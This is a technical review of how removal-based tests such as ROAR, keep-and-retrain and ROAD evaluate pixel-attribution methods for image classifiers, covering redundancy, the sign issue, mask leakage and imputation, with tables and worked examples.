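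The credit data are an even weaker test. About 78% of the customers did not default, so predicting "no default" for everyone would beat the original network's accuracy of 77.4%. We can't learn much about the network's features from accuracy when the full model does no better than a constant answer. The methods were much further apart on artificial data with known answers. Katakam's own method had the best rank correlation on all three of those tasks, though it came last on the income data.

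In *Spectral Integrated Gradients for Coarse-to-Fine Feature Attribution*, Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026) draw a much stronger conclusion from ROAR. Their method changes the path that Integrated Gradients follows from the black image to the real one, so that broad structures appear before fine detail. On CIFAR-10, accuracy fell to about 30% with half the pixels removed, and the area under the accuracy curve was lower than for any other method they compared. They write that this shows their method "most accurately identifies the discriminative features" behind the model's decisions.

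ROAR measures the accuracy of newly trained networks, so it can't establish that about the original model. Kim and colleagues also describe their maps as cleaner and more coherent than those of Integrated Gradients, and Zhang and colleagues had already found that smoothing alone can improve a ROAR score on the same dataset. Kim and colleagues report other tests that favour their method, including insertion and deletion scores. They could check whether the new path finds better pixels or only makes smoother maps by blurring the competing methods' maps by a similar amount and running ROAR again.

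## Interpreting a score worse than random

If an attribution contained no information about which pixels matter, deleting its top-ranked pixels should do about as much damage as deleting pixels at random. On ImageNet, deleting the 90% of pixels ranked highest by the gradient lowered accuracy by about three percentage points less than deleting a random 90%. The lowest-ranked tenth that remained was therefore more useful to a newly trained network than a random tenth, which noise in the attribution can't explain.

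At least four things could cause this, and each should leave a different trace:

| Possible cause | What would point to it |
|---|---|
| The attribution is bad | It highlights regions that are known to be irrelevant |
| The evidence is redundant | New networks do well on the removed pixels alone and on the remaining pixels alone |
| The original network ignored useful evidence | Swapping the remaining pixels between images barely changes its output, but a new network can learn from them |
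| Strongly negative scores stayed in place | Ranking by magnitude improves the result |

Several of these can be true of the same image. The shape of the mask may also help the retrained network, regardless of what the remaining pixels contain.

### Redundant evidence

Even a perfectly faithful attribution can do worse than random. Suppose each picture shows a boxer dog or a cat and has only four features. The collar and the muzzle each reveal the class, and two background features don't. The network's output depends mostly on the collar, slightly on the background and not at all on the muzzle, so a faithful attribution ranks the muzzle last.

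Deleting the top three features leaves the muzzle in every picture, and a retrained network reaches 100% accuracy. Deleting three features at random leaves the collar or the muzzle in only half of the pictures. A retrained network classifies those correctly and is right by chance on half of the rest, so its accuracy is 75%.

Hooker and colleagues acknowledge this problem for decision stumps, very simple models that ignore most of their inputs. A random ranking can then appear to beat the best possible one, so they advise recomputing the attribution after each retraining. They considered recomputing unnecessary for deep networks, where every feature can contribute to the output. They expected redundancy to show up as a sharp drop in accuracy once the last copy of the evidence was gone, but in the four-feature example that drop comes only after all four features are removed.

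Photographs contain a lot of redundant evidence. Carter, Jain and colleagues (2020), in *Overinterpretation reveals image classification model pathologies*, searched each CIFAR-10 image for the 5% of pixels that best preserved a network's confidence. One ResNet-18 classified images reduced to these pixels with 94.8% accuracy, but a second ResNet-18, trained from a different random start, was only 25.8% accurate. New networks trained on such reduced images lost little accuracy, although the positions of the chosen pixels may have helped them.

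The second network may have failed partly because what remained of the images was unlike its training data. Still, the simplest explanation is that the two networks rely on different pixels. If so, deleting the pixels one network relies on may leave enough information to train another.

Madsen, Meade and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating the Faithfulness of Importance Measures in NLP*, tried the remedy that Hooker and colleagues had suggested. Their test, Recursive ROAR, removes the top-ranked tenth of the words, retrains the model, recomputes the attributions for the retrained model and then removes the next tenth. In their example, a reviewer writes that a movie is "great" and that they "really liked it". Ordinary ROAR might remove "great" and then "movie", so the model could still predict the sentiment from "liked". A model retrained without "great" has to rely on "liked", so a faithful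 attribution now ranks that word first.

On long medical records used to identify diabetes, the gradient beat random removal only under recursive ROAR. This is good evidence that redundancy had hidden a useful attribution. Madsen and colleagues also ran both versions on the sixteen-feature dataset, ranking features by a linear model's weights. Recursive ROAR gave the same curve as removing features in the correct order, while ordinary ROAR gave a worse one.

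The drawback is that each round explains a different model, so after the first round the test evaluates the attribution method in general rather than the original model's map. It also needs new attributions for the whole dataset at every removal ratio, which Hooker and colleagues said was impossible at their scale.

### Evidence the network ignored

Deep networks can ignore predictive features too. In the experiments of *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks* (2020), a simple feature and several complex ones each predicted the label perfectly. The networks relied only on the simple one, and randomising the complex features did not change their performance.

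*A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias* (Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues, 2026) offers an explanation. In this theory, a network learns a complex feature only if the improvement in its predictions outweighs the added complexity, and more training data can make the feature worth learning. If a boxer dog's muzzle adds no information beyond what its collar provides, learning the muzzle won't improve predictions, however large the dataset. It can improve them once a tester deletes the collar and retrains the network.

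To check for this, a tester can swap the remaining pixels between images of different classes and run the original network. If its output barely changes, it was not using those pixels. A large change is harder to interpret, because the unfamiliar mixture of two photographs may have caused it.

Hooker and colleagues recommend masking, before retraining, any inputs that the model is known to ignore. This is easy for a table column with a weight of zero, but much harder for an animal's muzzle, which appears in a different place in every photograph.

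### A bad attribution

Sometimes the attribution is wrong. In the two-block images that Shah and colleagues built, the gradient highlighted the uninformative pattern as well as the digit, although blanking the pattern changed almost none of the network's predictions. Redundancy can't explain this, because the pattern contains no information about the class. The gradient's sign can't explain it either, because Shah and colleagues ranked pixels by magnitude.

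When the digit was always in the top block, the gradient stopped highlighting the pattern. A mathematical analysis of a simplified version of the data showed that a very wide network with one hidden layer can have equally large gradients everywhere the signal might appear, including places where it is absent from the current image.

The evidence from photographs is less direct. For ordinary ResNets on CIFAR-10 and a ten-class version of ImageNet, new networks learned more from the pixels with the smallest gradients than from those with the largest, whenever they were given less than 40% of the image. The results without retraining were similar but less consistent across network designs. Retraining is therefore unlikely to be the only reason the gradient scored poorly.

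### The sign issue

A signed ranking puts strongly negative pixels last, so ROAR removes them last. If half of the scores are negative, removing the top 90% of pixels leaves only the most negative tenth of the image.

In *Rethinking Explanation Evaluation under the Retraining Scheme* (AAAI 2026), Cai, Ardoin and colleagues point out that the pixels with negative scores, which ROAR leaves in place, often lie on the object and can still identify it. They call this the sign issue. In one of their handwritten 7s, these pixels form a 1, and their scores are presumably negative because the same strokes would also fit a 1. In a real 1, those strokes would have positive scores, so ROAR would delete them. A new network trained on the modified images could then learn to label a visible 1 as a 7.

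Their theorem generalises this. For example, a feature may occur in two classes but be more informative about the second than about the first. ROAR deletes it from images of the second class, where its score is high, and leaves it in images of the first class, where its score is negative. According to the theorem, the feature therefore becomes more informative about the first class than it was before.

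For example, suppose a dataset has equal numbers of boxers, cats and goldfish, and all of the cats and 30% of the boxers have pointed ears. The mutual information between having pointed ears and being a boxer is 0.03 bits. After ROAR deletes the cats' ears, only boxers have visible pointed ears, and it rises to 0.18 bits. This assumes that the new network can't tell deleted ears from absent ones.

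However, the theorem is not always true. If only 10% of the boxers have pointed ears, the information falls from 0.13 to 0.05 bits. Pointed ears were good evidence that an animal was not a boxer, and deleting the cats' ears removes that evidence. The proof fails here because its approximation is accurate only if the feature disappears from a small share of the images.

Even where the theorem holds, it doesn't show that ROAR leaves more evidence than random deletion does. When 30% of the boxers have pointed ears, deletion reduces the information the ears provide about which of the three animals is in the picture from 0.69 bits to 0.18 bits, even though the ears then provide more information about boxers.

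Cai and colleagues relate their theorem to a problem that Lundberg and colleagues raised in 2020 for two-class models. A retrained model can switch from one feature to another that is correlated with it. This can happen without any negative scores, so it is closer to the collar and the muzzle than to the sign issue.

### How part of the object gets a negative score

One source of negative scores is the softmax, the formula that turns logits into probabilities. Suppose that classes A and B have equal logits, so each has a probability of 0.50. A feature then adds 1 to A's logit and 2 to B's. The new probability of A is

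$$p_A = \frac{e^1}{e^1 + e^2} \approx 0.27$$

The feature raises A's logit, but it raises B's more, so its attribution is +1 for A's logit and −0.23 for A's probability. With more than two classes, Cai and colleagues compute $e$ raised to the feature's contribution to each class's logit. The attribution to A's probability is negative if A's value is below the average for the other classes, weighted by their probabilities without the feature.

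This can't explain the results of Hooker and colleagues, who computed attributions for the logit. A simpler explanation for the plain gradient's negative scores is that their sign depends on whether the evidence is dark or bright. ROAR can therefore leave a boxer dog's dark muzzle in place even though it is evidence for the right class.

### Three more datasets

Cai and colleagues repeated the test on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and STL-10, another set of small photographs in ten classes. They also ran the reverse test, keep and retrain, which keeps the top-ranked pixels and deletes the rest. The table gives the average accuracy, in per cent, of five new networks when a tenth of the pixels remained. A good attribution should give low accuracy in the "bottom" columns, which are the ROAR results, and high accuracy in the "top" columns.

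| Ranking | MNIST, bottom 10% left | MNIST, top 10% left | CIFAR-10, bottom 10% left | CIFAR-10, top 10% left | STL-10, bottom 10% left | STL-10, top 10% left |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 78.62 | 78.62 | 63.34 | 63.34 | 60.19 | 60.19 |
| Gradient | 88.93 | 94.38 | 74.05 | 72.58 | 62.16 | 60.42 |
| SmoothGrad | 89.30 | 97.34 | 84.16 | 83.45 | 65.85 | 62.71 |
| Integrated Gradients | 97.02 | 98.99 | 79.54 | 83.86 | 60.66 | 71.99 |

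All three methods did worse than random on ROAR, as Cai and colleagues write, except that Integrated Gradients on STL-10 differed from random by only half a point, less than the variation between runs.

The 97.02% on MNIST illustrates the sign issue. Only about a fifth of the pixels in an MNIST image belong to the digit. With a black reference input, Integrated Gradients gives the black background a score of zero, so the digit's negative pixels rank last and are removed last. If about half of the digit's pixels are negative, they make up almost all of the tenth of pixels that remain, and the new network is trained on about half of every digit, compared with only a tenth under random deletion.

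The attributions look much better under keep and retrain. Integrated Gradients comes first on all three datasets. Cai and colleagues expected this from its theory and treat it as a sign that the test works. But the method's lead over SmoothGrad on CIFAR-10 is only 0.4 points, again less than the variation between runs. The test also fills deleted pixels with the reference input that Integrated Gradients uses, which gives that method an advantage. And if we trust the test because it ranks Integrated Gradients first, that ranking can't also be independent support for the method.

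In an appendix, Cai and colleagues suggest reading the two tests together. If an attribution has its signs right, the tenth of inputs it scores highest should be more useful than the tenth it scores lowest. Integrated Gradients passes this check on all three datasets. The gradient and SmoothGrad pass only on MNIST, though most of their failures on the photographs are small.

There is less evidence for ranking by magnitude. Cai and colleagues report that it beats random deletion by six points. That figure matches an ImageNet test in which they retrained only the network's final layer, and Integrated Gradients scored 6.92% against 12.98% for random deletion. In the same set-up, magnitude ranking helped a lot on MNIST (11.35% against 32.87%) and slightly on STL-10, but not on CIFAR-10 (19.65% against 19.12%). Cai and colleagues give no table of results for magnitude ranking with full retraining.

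### Keeping the top pixels on ImageNet

Hooker and colleagues had already run keep and retrain on their own three datasets. These are their ImageNet results, again with a tenth of the pixels left. The noise-averaging methods use the plain gradient.

| Ranking | Top 10% left (higher is better) | Bottom 10% left (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 63.60 | 63.53 |
| Sobel filter | 65.79 | 65.94 |
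| Gradient | 67.63 | 66.75 |
| Integrated Gradients | 70.38 | 68.20 |
| Guided backpropagation | 71.03 | 70.38 |
| SmoothGrad | 70.47 | 70.10 |
| SmoothGrad-Squared | 63.25 | 11.09 |
| VarGrad | 53.38 | 10.41 |

When Hooker and colleagues kept the top pixels and retrained, instead of removing them, the order of the methods nearly reversed. Guided backpropagation went from worst to best, and VarGrad went from first to last. Sarpong and Commey call keep and retrain the "dual" of ROAR, but the two tests can disagree.

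VarGrad's 53.38% may come from a failed training run or a misprint, in which case its true score was about level with random. SmoothGrad-Squared produces similar maps and scored 63.25%, and the two methods were within 0.1 points of each other when 30% of the pixels remained.

Hooker and colleagues considered keep and retrain a weak test because most methods scored in a narrow range. Cai and colleagues reply that ROAR seems to separate methods better only because the comparison mixes signed scores with magnitudes. The Birdsnap results mostly support this reply. Across all attribution methods, accuracy with a tenth of the pixels left varied by 60 points in ROAR and 18 points in keep and retrain. Among the signed methods, it varied by 17 points in ROAR and 13 points in keep and retrain.

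Cai and colleagues also argue that keep and retrain uses a better criterion. To do well on ROAR, an attribution has to find all the evidence in the image, including evidence the network never used. Under keep and retrain, only the top pixels need to be useful. If the network relies on the collar, an attribution that ranks the collar first will pass, wherever it ranks the muzzle.

But an attribution that wrongly ranked the muzzle first would also pass, because a new network can learn from either. The test is also easy to pass. Even the Sobel filter, which doesn't use the network at all, beat a random ranking by two points on ImageNet and by more than seven on Birdsnap.

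Beating random doesn't show that a ranking puts the most important inputs first, because a reversed ranking can beat random too. If the Integrated Gradients ranking were reversed, its top tenth would be the original bottom tenth, whose removal gave 68.20% accuracy after retraining. The reversed ranking would therefore beat random by 4.6 points, compared with 6.8 for the original. The 2.2-point gap between removing the top and bottom tenths is better evidence for the method than either comparison with random. The gap is also positive on Food-101 (1.5 points) and Birdsnap (2.3 points).

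Keep-and-retrain is the fairer test when the evidence is redundant, but only if the tester compares the top and bottom of the ranking. On that comparison, SmoothGrad-Squared is far ahead of every other method in the ImageNet table except the closely related VarGrad. Almost all of its lead comes from the pixels it ranks last.

### How much the sign explains

On ImageNet, both ends of the Integrated Gradients ranking are more informative than a random tenth of the image. This fits the sign issue well, because both ends should be informative if large scores of either sign mark useful pixels. Ranking by magnitude would move both ends to the top, where ROAR deletes them.

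Squaring the scores of a single map, which removes their sign, made the gradient, Integrated Gradients and guided backpropagation only slightly better than random. The pixels left in the image were the tenth with scores closest to zero, yet new networks could still learn almost as much from them as from a random tenth. The sign can explain why these methods did worse than random before squaring, but not why they did only slightly better afterwards. Redundancy could explain that, since an unimportant pixel often resembles an important neighbour, but so could a bad attribution.

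The sign explanation also can't account for the Sobel filter's results. The filter gives high scores to edges and low scores to flat areas, so removing the highest-scoring pixels doesn't selectively leave evidence against a class. It still did worse than random at 90% removal on all three datasets, by 6 points on Birdsnap. Something other than sign, perhaps the shape of the mask, must therefore be able to produce a score worse than random.

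## Stopping the mask from revealing the class: noisy linear imputation and ROAD

The Sobel filter does poorly in ROAR, possibly because the positions of the removed pixels can trace an object's outline. A network trained on such images could learn to recognise a bird from that outline, even if the remaining pixels show little of the bird.

A retrained network can infer the class from where pixels are missing, regardless of what the remaining pixels show. Rong, Leemann and colleagues (2022) call this problem "class information leakage" in *A Consistent and Efficient Evaluation Strategy for Attribution Methods*. They designed a fill that makes the removed pixels hard to detect, and used it to build a removal test called ROAD (RemOve And Debias), which doesn't retrain the network.

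Random deletion can't leak the class, because it chooses which pixels to remove in the same way for every class. When a ROAR comparison fills the removed pixels with a constant, the leak can therefore worsen the score of any attribution method but not that of the random control.

### Reading the class from the holes

Suppose a classifier predicts whether an object is on the left or the right of an image. A good attribution ranks the object's pixels highest, so ROAR paints them grey, leaving a grey patch where the object was. A new network trained on these images can learn to predict the side from the patch and classify every image correctly. ROAR counts high accuracy against an attribution, so this good attribution gets the worst possible score.

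In keep and retrain, the same leak raises the attribution's score. Rong and colleagues imagine an attribution that blanks out images from the top for one class and from the bottom for the other. It explains nothing, but a new network can tell the classes apart perfectly from the mask alone, and in this test high accuracy counts in the attribution's favour.

So a method whose masks reveal the class will tend to look bad in ROAR and good in keep and retrain. This fits the ImageNet results of Hooker and colleagues, where guided backpropagation did worst in ROAR and best in keep and retrain. It could also explain why removing the 90% of pixels that SmoothGrad ranked highest lowered a new network's accuracy on Food-101 by only 1.4 points.

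Attribution maps are especially likely to reveal the class because testers compute them for the class that the original network predicts, on test images as well as training images. If "boxer" maps tend to have a different shape from "cat" maps, the masks reveal the original network's prediction to the new one. Rong and colleagues note that Jethani and colleagues reported a similar problem in 2021 with networks trained to produce explanations.

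### Three sources of the score

Let $Y$ be the class, $M$ the mask and $X'$ the altered image. A retrained network sees only $X'$, so its accuracy depends on $I(X';Y)$, the information that the altered image gives about the class. For two equally common classes and the best possible classifier, this information limits the accuracy on both sides:

$$\frac{1 + I(X';Y)}{2} \;\le\; \text{accuracy} \;\le\; H_2^{-1}\big(1 - I(X';Y)\big)$$

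Here $H_2^{-1}$ converts an uncertainty in bits into the corresponding probability of being right, which is at least ½. For example, the unreliable collar provides 0.53 bits of information, so accuracy can be between 76.5% and 90%. Less information nearly always means lower accuracy, so Rong and colleagues analyse information instead of accuracy.

The mask and the altered image together give some amount of information about the class, and there are two ways to count it. One starts with the mask and adds whatever the image contributes beyond it:

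$$I(X',M;Y) = I(M;Y) + I(X';Y \mid M)$$

The other starts with the image and adds whatever the mask contributes:

$$I(X',M;Y) = I(X';Y) + I(M;Y \mid X')$$

Setting the two right-hand sides equal and solving for $I(X';Y)$ gives

$$\underbrace{I(X';Y)}_{\text{evaluation outcome}} = \underbrace{I(X';Y \mid M)}_{\text{feature information}} + \underbrace{I(M;Y)}_{\text{mask information}} - \underbrace{I(M;Y \mid X')}_{\text{mitigator}}$$

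The mitigator is the information about the class that the mask adds for someone who has already seen the altered image. If the removed pixels can't be detected in that image, the mitigator can be large enough to cancel the mask information.

With a constant fill, the mitigator vanishes. If every removed pixel has the same recognisable colour, anyone can recover the mask from the altered image, so no uncertainty about the mask remains. The mask can't add more information than there is uncertainty about it, which gives

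$$0 \;\le\; I(M;Y \mid X') \;\le\; H(M \mid X') = 0$$

The mask information then goes straight into the score. In the left-or-right example, assume that the mask covers the whole object and the background is the same for both classes:

| | Constant fill | Invisible fill |
|---|---|---|
| Feature information | 0 bits | 0 bits |
| Mask information | 1 bit | 1 bit |
| Mitigator | 0 bits | 1 bit |
| Evaluation outcome | 1 bit | 0 bits |
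| Best possible accuracy | 100% | 50% |

The names of the terms are a little misleading. If boxers and cats always get differently shaped masks, the "feature information" is zero, because the mask already determines the class. But if the boxer's muzzle stays visible, a network could still recognise the boxer from it without using the mask. So a large mask term shows only that a network could infer the class from the mask's shape.

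This also limits what any fill can achieve. Ideally, the altered image would contain no information about the mask, but Rong and colleagues point out that if the altered image and the mask both depend on the class, they must share some information about it. In the muzzle example they share one bit, however well the fill hides the holes.

### Training a network on masks alone

Rong and colleagues measured the leak on CIFAR-10, using a ResNet-18 that was about 85% accurate on full images. They tested eight attribution methods: Integrated Gradients, guided backpropagation, and the SmoothGrad, SmoothGrad-Squared and VarGrad versions of each.

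They first trained a new ResNet-18 on the yes/no masks, without pixel values. It classified almost 80% of the test images correctly when the masks came from the SmoothGrad version of Integrated Gradients. Those masks therefore contain nearly as much usable information about the class as the photographs.

They then checked whether a small network with three convolutional layers could find the mask in an altered image by classifying each pixel as original or filled in. The network made almost no mistakes when the fill was the mean colour, so the mitigator must be close to zero.

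Rong and colleagues go too far when they conclude that the pixel values "do not play an important role in the evaluation", because a network that sees both the holes and the remaining pixels may rely mostly on the pixels. A better way to measure the leak's effect is to hide the holes and see how much the retrained accuracy changes.

### Filling holes from their neighbours

Noisy linear imputation assumes that each missing pixel is a weighted mean of its eight neighbours. This is reasonable for photographs. On CIFAR-10, the correlation between a pixel and its direct neighbours is 0.89, and 0.82 for its diagonal neighbours. Direct neighbours get twice the weight of diagonal ones, and the weights have to add up to 1:

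$$x_p = \tfrac{1}{6}\sum_{q \in D_p} x_q + \tfrac{1}{12}\sum_{q \in G_p} x_q$$

Here $D_p$ contains the four direct neighbours of the missing pixel $p$, and $G_p$ its four diagonal neighbours. If all eight are known, the equation gives the value of $p$ directly. If some are also missing, each missing pixel has its own equation, and the tester solves the equations together.

For example, suppose two missing pixels, $a$ and $b$, lie side by side and all their other neighbours are known. For each pixel, the missing neighbour has a weight of 1/6, so the known neighbours have a combined weight of 5/6. If the known neighbours of $a$ have a weighted mean of 90 and those of $b$ a weighted mean of 60, then

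$$a = \tfrac{5}{6}\cdot 90 + \tfrac{b}{6} = 75 + \tfrac{b}{6}, \qquad b = \tfrac{5}{6}\cdot 60 + \tfrac{a}{6} = 50 + \tfrac{a}{6}$$

Substituting the second equation into the first gives $\tfrac{35}{36}a = 83.3$, so $a \approx 85.7$ and $b \approx 64.3$. Each estimate shifts slightly towards the values around the other missing pixel.

The same method fills larger holes. Removing 90% of a 32 × 32 image gives 922 equations with 922 unknowns. Their matrix has about 850,000 entries, but each equation involves at most nine pixels, so at least 99% of the entries are zero. Standard solvers for such sparse systems are fast. The three colour channels share the same matrix.

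A pixel at the edge of the image has fewer than eight neighbours. In the published code, Leemann (2022) leaves out the neighbours that don't exist and rescales the remaining weights so they still add up to 1.

The last step adds random noise with standard deviation $\sigma = 0.1$ to every filled pixel. Without this noise, a network could learn to spot pixels that exactly equal the weighted mean of their neighbours.

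The noise has a standard deviation of 0.1 in the paper, but the default is 0.01 in Leemann's code and in Quantus, a library of tests for explanations. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, 0.1 is about 25 of the 255 brightness steps, and 0.01 is between two and three. The stronger noise might show up as grain in a clear sky, while the weaker noise might leave filled pixels looking too smooth in grass or fur. Anyone reporting a ROAD score should therefore state the noise level.

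The detector network made far more mistakes with this fill than with the mean colour, though fewer than it would have if the holes were invisible. Large holes are probably the easiest to spot. Before the noise is added, every filled value is a blend of the known pixels around the hole, so a large hole becomes a smooth patch without texture.

### Accuracy with the holes hidden

These are the accuracies, in per cent, for the SmoothGrad version of Integrated Gradients when the most relevant pixels go first:

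| Pixels removed | New network, constant fill | New network, noisy linear | Original network, constant fill | Original network, noisy linear |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 74.94 | 69.72 | 44.06 | 67.66 |
| 30% | 75.62 | 67.28 | 21.99 | 54.05 |
| 50% | 74.95 | 67.52 | 14.67 | 45.63 |
| 90% | 65.18 | 60.37 | 10.90 | 24.55 |

Hiding the holes lowers the new network's accuracy by five to eight points. Some of this drop probably comes from removing the leak. The leak's true effect could be larger, because the fill also restores some of the deleted content, which raises accuracy.

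When the least relevant pixels were removed first, the new network's accuracy at 50% removal was almost the same with a constant fill (81.34%) as with noisy linear imputation (81.31%). The remaining pixels were probably informative enough that the mask added little.

The drop of five to eight points was enough to reverse a ranking. Among the four versions of Integrated Gradients, the retrained results gave these orders, from best to worst:

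| Removal order | Constant fill | Noisy linear imputation |
|---|---|---|
| Most relevant first | plain, VarGrad, SmoothGrad-Squared, SmoothGrad | SmoothGrad, plain, SmoothGrad-Squared, VarGrad |
| Least relevant first | SmoothGrad, plain, SmoothGrad-Squared, VarGrad | SmoothGrad, plain, SmoothGrad-Squared, VarGrad |

SmoothGrad moved from worst to best under most-relevant-first removal, and the two removal orders now agree. SmoothGrad also had the most revealing masks, so we would expect this change if the leak had been lowering its ranking.

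This seriously challenges ROAR's poor result for SmoothGrad, but it doesn't overturn the ImageNet results. On ImageNet, SmoothGrad-Squared and VarGrad won by more than 50 points at 90% removal, whereas on CIFAR-10 plain Integrated Gradients already beat both with the constant fill.

Rong and colleagues also ranked all eight methods at each removal ratio and calculated Spearman rank correlations between the tests. A correlation of 1 means two tests rank the methods identically, 0 means the rankings are unrelated, and −1 means one ranking reverses the other.

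| Tests compared | Constant fill | Noisy linear imputation |
|---|---|---|
| Most vs least relevant first, new networks | −0.01 | 0.61 |
| Most vs least relevant first, original network | 0.01 | 0.58 |
| New vs original network, most relevant first | 0.15 | 0.84 |
| New vs original network, least relevant first | 0.09 | 0.94 |

The improvement is large in every row, but 0.6 is still only moderate agreement. With eight methods, a single rank correlation must reach about 0.74 to be significant at the usual 5% level. Averaging over several removal ratios helps, but less than independent tests would, because all the ratios use the same attribution maps. The eight methods are also variants of just two, so the results give little evidence about how methods such as Grad-CAM would fare.

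### Dropping the retraining

The last two rows of the table support dropping retraining. ROAR retrains because the original network responds unpredictably to unfamiliar images. If the methods rank in nearly the same order on the original and retrained networks when the fill is less conspicuous, retraining adds little. Rong and colleagues therefore recommend using noisy linear imputation with the original network, which is the ROAD test.

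Testing one attribution method took 33 seconds with ROAD and 3,903 seconds with ROAR on the same graphics card. ROAD therefore took 0.85% of the time, though the ROAD paper gives 0.7% in its text and 0.9% in its table. Nearly all of the time saved comes from skipping the retraining, since retraining with noisy linear imputation took 4,686 seconds, longer than ROAR.

ROAD also tests the network that the attribution is supposed to explain, not a new one that may have learned to use different pixels.

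Using the original network also mostly removes the leak, whatever the fill, because that network never learned which holes go with which class. It might still classify a dog-shaped grey hole as a dog. ROAD's fill mainly helps by making the altered images less unfamiliar to the network.

Images filled in by noisy linear imputation are still somewhat unfamiliar to the original network. In the accuracy table, it trails the new network by two points at 10% removal, 22 points at 50% and 36 points at 90%. With the constant fill, the gap at 50% is 60 points. The rankings agree much better than the accuracies do, so a ROAD curve is more useful for comparing methods than for estimating how much information the removed pixels contained.

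ROAD's correlation of 0.84 is with a version of ROAR that uses the new fill. Its correlation with ROAR as Hooker and colleagues ran it is 0.66, so ROAD is also not a faster way to get the original ROAR's ranking.

### A better inpainter and a second dataset

If the leak is the main reason why the two removal orders disagree, a fill that hides the holes even better should make them agree even more. Rong and colleagues tried this with GAIN, which fills in missing values using a generative adversarial network (GAN), a generator trained to fool a second network that looks for filled-in values. GAIN's holes were the hardest for the detector to find. They also repeated the tests on Food-101, using a ResNet-50 and larger photographs. The rank correlations were:

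| Tests compared | CIFAR-10, GAN | Food-101, constant | Food-101, noisy linear | Food-101, GAN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Most vs least relevant first, new networks | 0.32 | −0.26 | 0.26 | 0.32 |
| Most vs least relevant first, original network | −0.07 | 0.32 | −0.03 | −0.44 |
| New vs original network, most relevant first | 0.84 | 0.12 | 0.81 | 0.67 |
| New vs original network, least relevant first | 0.90 | 0.02 | 0.81 | 0.54 |

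On CIFAR-10, the GAN hid which pixels had been removed better than noisy linear imputation did, but the removal orders agreed less. Agreement was 0.32 instead of 0.61 for new networks, and −0.07 instead of 0.58 for the original one. Something other than class information leaking through the mask must therefore affect the agreement.

One candidate is the content the GAN invents. Rong and colleagues show a dog whose filled-in coat has patterns absent from the original photograph, and they report artefacts when most of the image is missing. The accuracies suggest the same problem. When only the top tenth of the pixels remained, as ranked by Integrated Gradients with SmoothGrad, the original network scored 57% with noisy linear imputation and 33% with the GAN.

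The Food-101 results are less favourable to ROAD than the main text of the paper suggests. They support dropping the retraining, since retrained and original networks agree at 0.81 in both removal orders. But for the original network, which ROAD uses, noisy linear imputation lowered the agreement between removal orders from 0.32 to −0.03. In the appendix, Rong and colleagues call this a slight decrease and explain that the methods' curves are often very close on this dataset, so small differences can change the ranking. That may be right, but it would mean that ROAD can't reliably rank these methods on Food-101.

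### Agreement is not accuracy

Two tests can agree because both are right or because both make the same mistake. Rong and colleagues had no dataset with known answers in this experiment, and their eight rankings don't include a random control.

ROAD was meant to improve on plain deletion tests, which remove the most relevant pixels first, fill them with a constant and use the original network. In their full set of correlations, the ranking from such a test on CIFAR-10 has a correlation of 0.81 with ROAD's least-relevant-first ranking, while ROAD's own two orders have a correlation of only 0.58. Agreement between rankings therefore doesn't prove that a test is good, since by that standard plain deletion would look better than ROAD's most-relevant-first version.

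It is also unclear how much the two removal orders should agree. *A Comprehensive and Reliable Feature Attribution Method* (2023) argues that they can rightly disagree, because pixels share information. If an attribution's top pixels are scattered, both they and the remaining pixels can show the object, so accuracy stays high in both orders. If the top pixels cover the object completely, the remaining pixels show little of it, so accuracy falls when the top pixels are removed first. The scattered map therefore scores badly when its top pixels are removed first and well when they are removed last, even if the mask doesn't reveal the class. Rong and colleagues also write that perfect agreement may not be desirable, since one method might be especially good at finding irrelevant pixels.

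### What the fill restores

Noisy linear imputation works best when known pixels surround each hole, so it restores more of the image when the holes are scattered. In *What Pixels Are Enough?*, Trędowicz, Struski and colleagues (2026) show how much this matters on ImageNet. They kept 10% of the pixels in each of 100 photographs, filled in the rest with ROAD's method, and recorded the probability that a vision transformer (ViT-S/16) and a convolutional network (ConvNeXt-Tiny) each assigned to the correct class.

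| Pixels kept (10%) | ViT-S/16 | ConvNeXt-Tiny |
|---|---|---|
| Random, scattered | 51.6% | 43.9% |
| Integrated Gradients, computed on the same network | 28.3% | 47.1% |
| Integrated Gradients, computed on the other network | 40.8% | 28.1% |
| A box in the centre | 13.5% | 17.4% |

Random pixels beat Integrated Gradients in three of the four comparisons. Keeping a random tenth of the pixels leaves gaps only about three pixels wide, and interpolating across them produces a blurry copy of the whole photograph. The centre box may contain more of the object, but there are no nearby pixels from which to interpolate the rest of the photograph. When Trędowicz and colleagues kept 20% of the pixels, Integrated Gradients did better in three of the four comparisons.

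So random pixels are not a lower limit for this version of ROAD, and an attribution that does worse than they do isn't necessarily useless. A tester can add a random control made of patches, which is fairer to methods with compact maps. The opposite removal order is also biased toward certain map shapes. Song, Cha and Seo (2023), in *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain*, found that blurring attribution maps improved their ROAD scores in 78 of 81 comparisons.

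Duan, Li and colleagues (2024), in *On the Evaluation Consistency of Attribution-based Explanations*, also object that ROAD fills in removed pixels with real values instead of dropping them, and that these values can affect the prediction. They compared eight attribution methods using six convolutional networks, four datasets and both removal orders. ROAD had made rankings more consistent on CIFAR-10, but in this wider comparison it did no better than simple baselines.

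ROAD also depends on neighbouring pixels resembling each other. Park, Seo and colleagues (2024) therefore say in *Geometric Remove-and-Retrain (GOAR)* that it applies only to images, and Quantus restricts it to image data. The columns of a table have no natural neighbours from which to estimate a missing value.

### ROAD in 2026

Researchers now use ROAD as a standard check on new attribution methods, but they don't always run both removal orders. *H-Sets* (2026) runs only the order that removes the most relevant pixels first, on the grounds that Rong and colleagues found the same results for both. But Rong and colleagues reported a correlation between the two orders of 0.58 on CIFAR-10 and −0.03 on Food-101.

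Trędowicz and colleagues ran both orders for ten methods on ViT-B/16, a larger vision transformer, and got very different rankings. Integrated Gradients came first when the least relevant pixels were removed first, but sixth when the most relevant were. LeGrad, a gradient method for transformers, came eighth in the first test and tied for first in the second. Across the ten methods, the rank correlation between the areas under the curve for the two orders is about −0.28. They describe ROAD's fill as removing both the out-of-distribution artefact and the leak, but their comparison with random pixels shows that the fill still favours some map shapes.

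The orders can also agree. *Spectral-Spatial Interpretation* (2026) tested nine methods on satellite images of burned land, and both orders gave the same ranking, with the paper's own method first. This agreement supports the method better than either order alone would, although several methods in the middle of the ranking are too close to separate. The paper describes ROAD as reducing some of the artefacts of removal, but not eliminating every shift in distribution.

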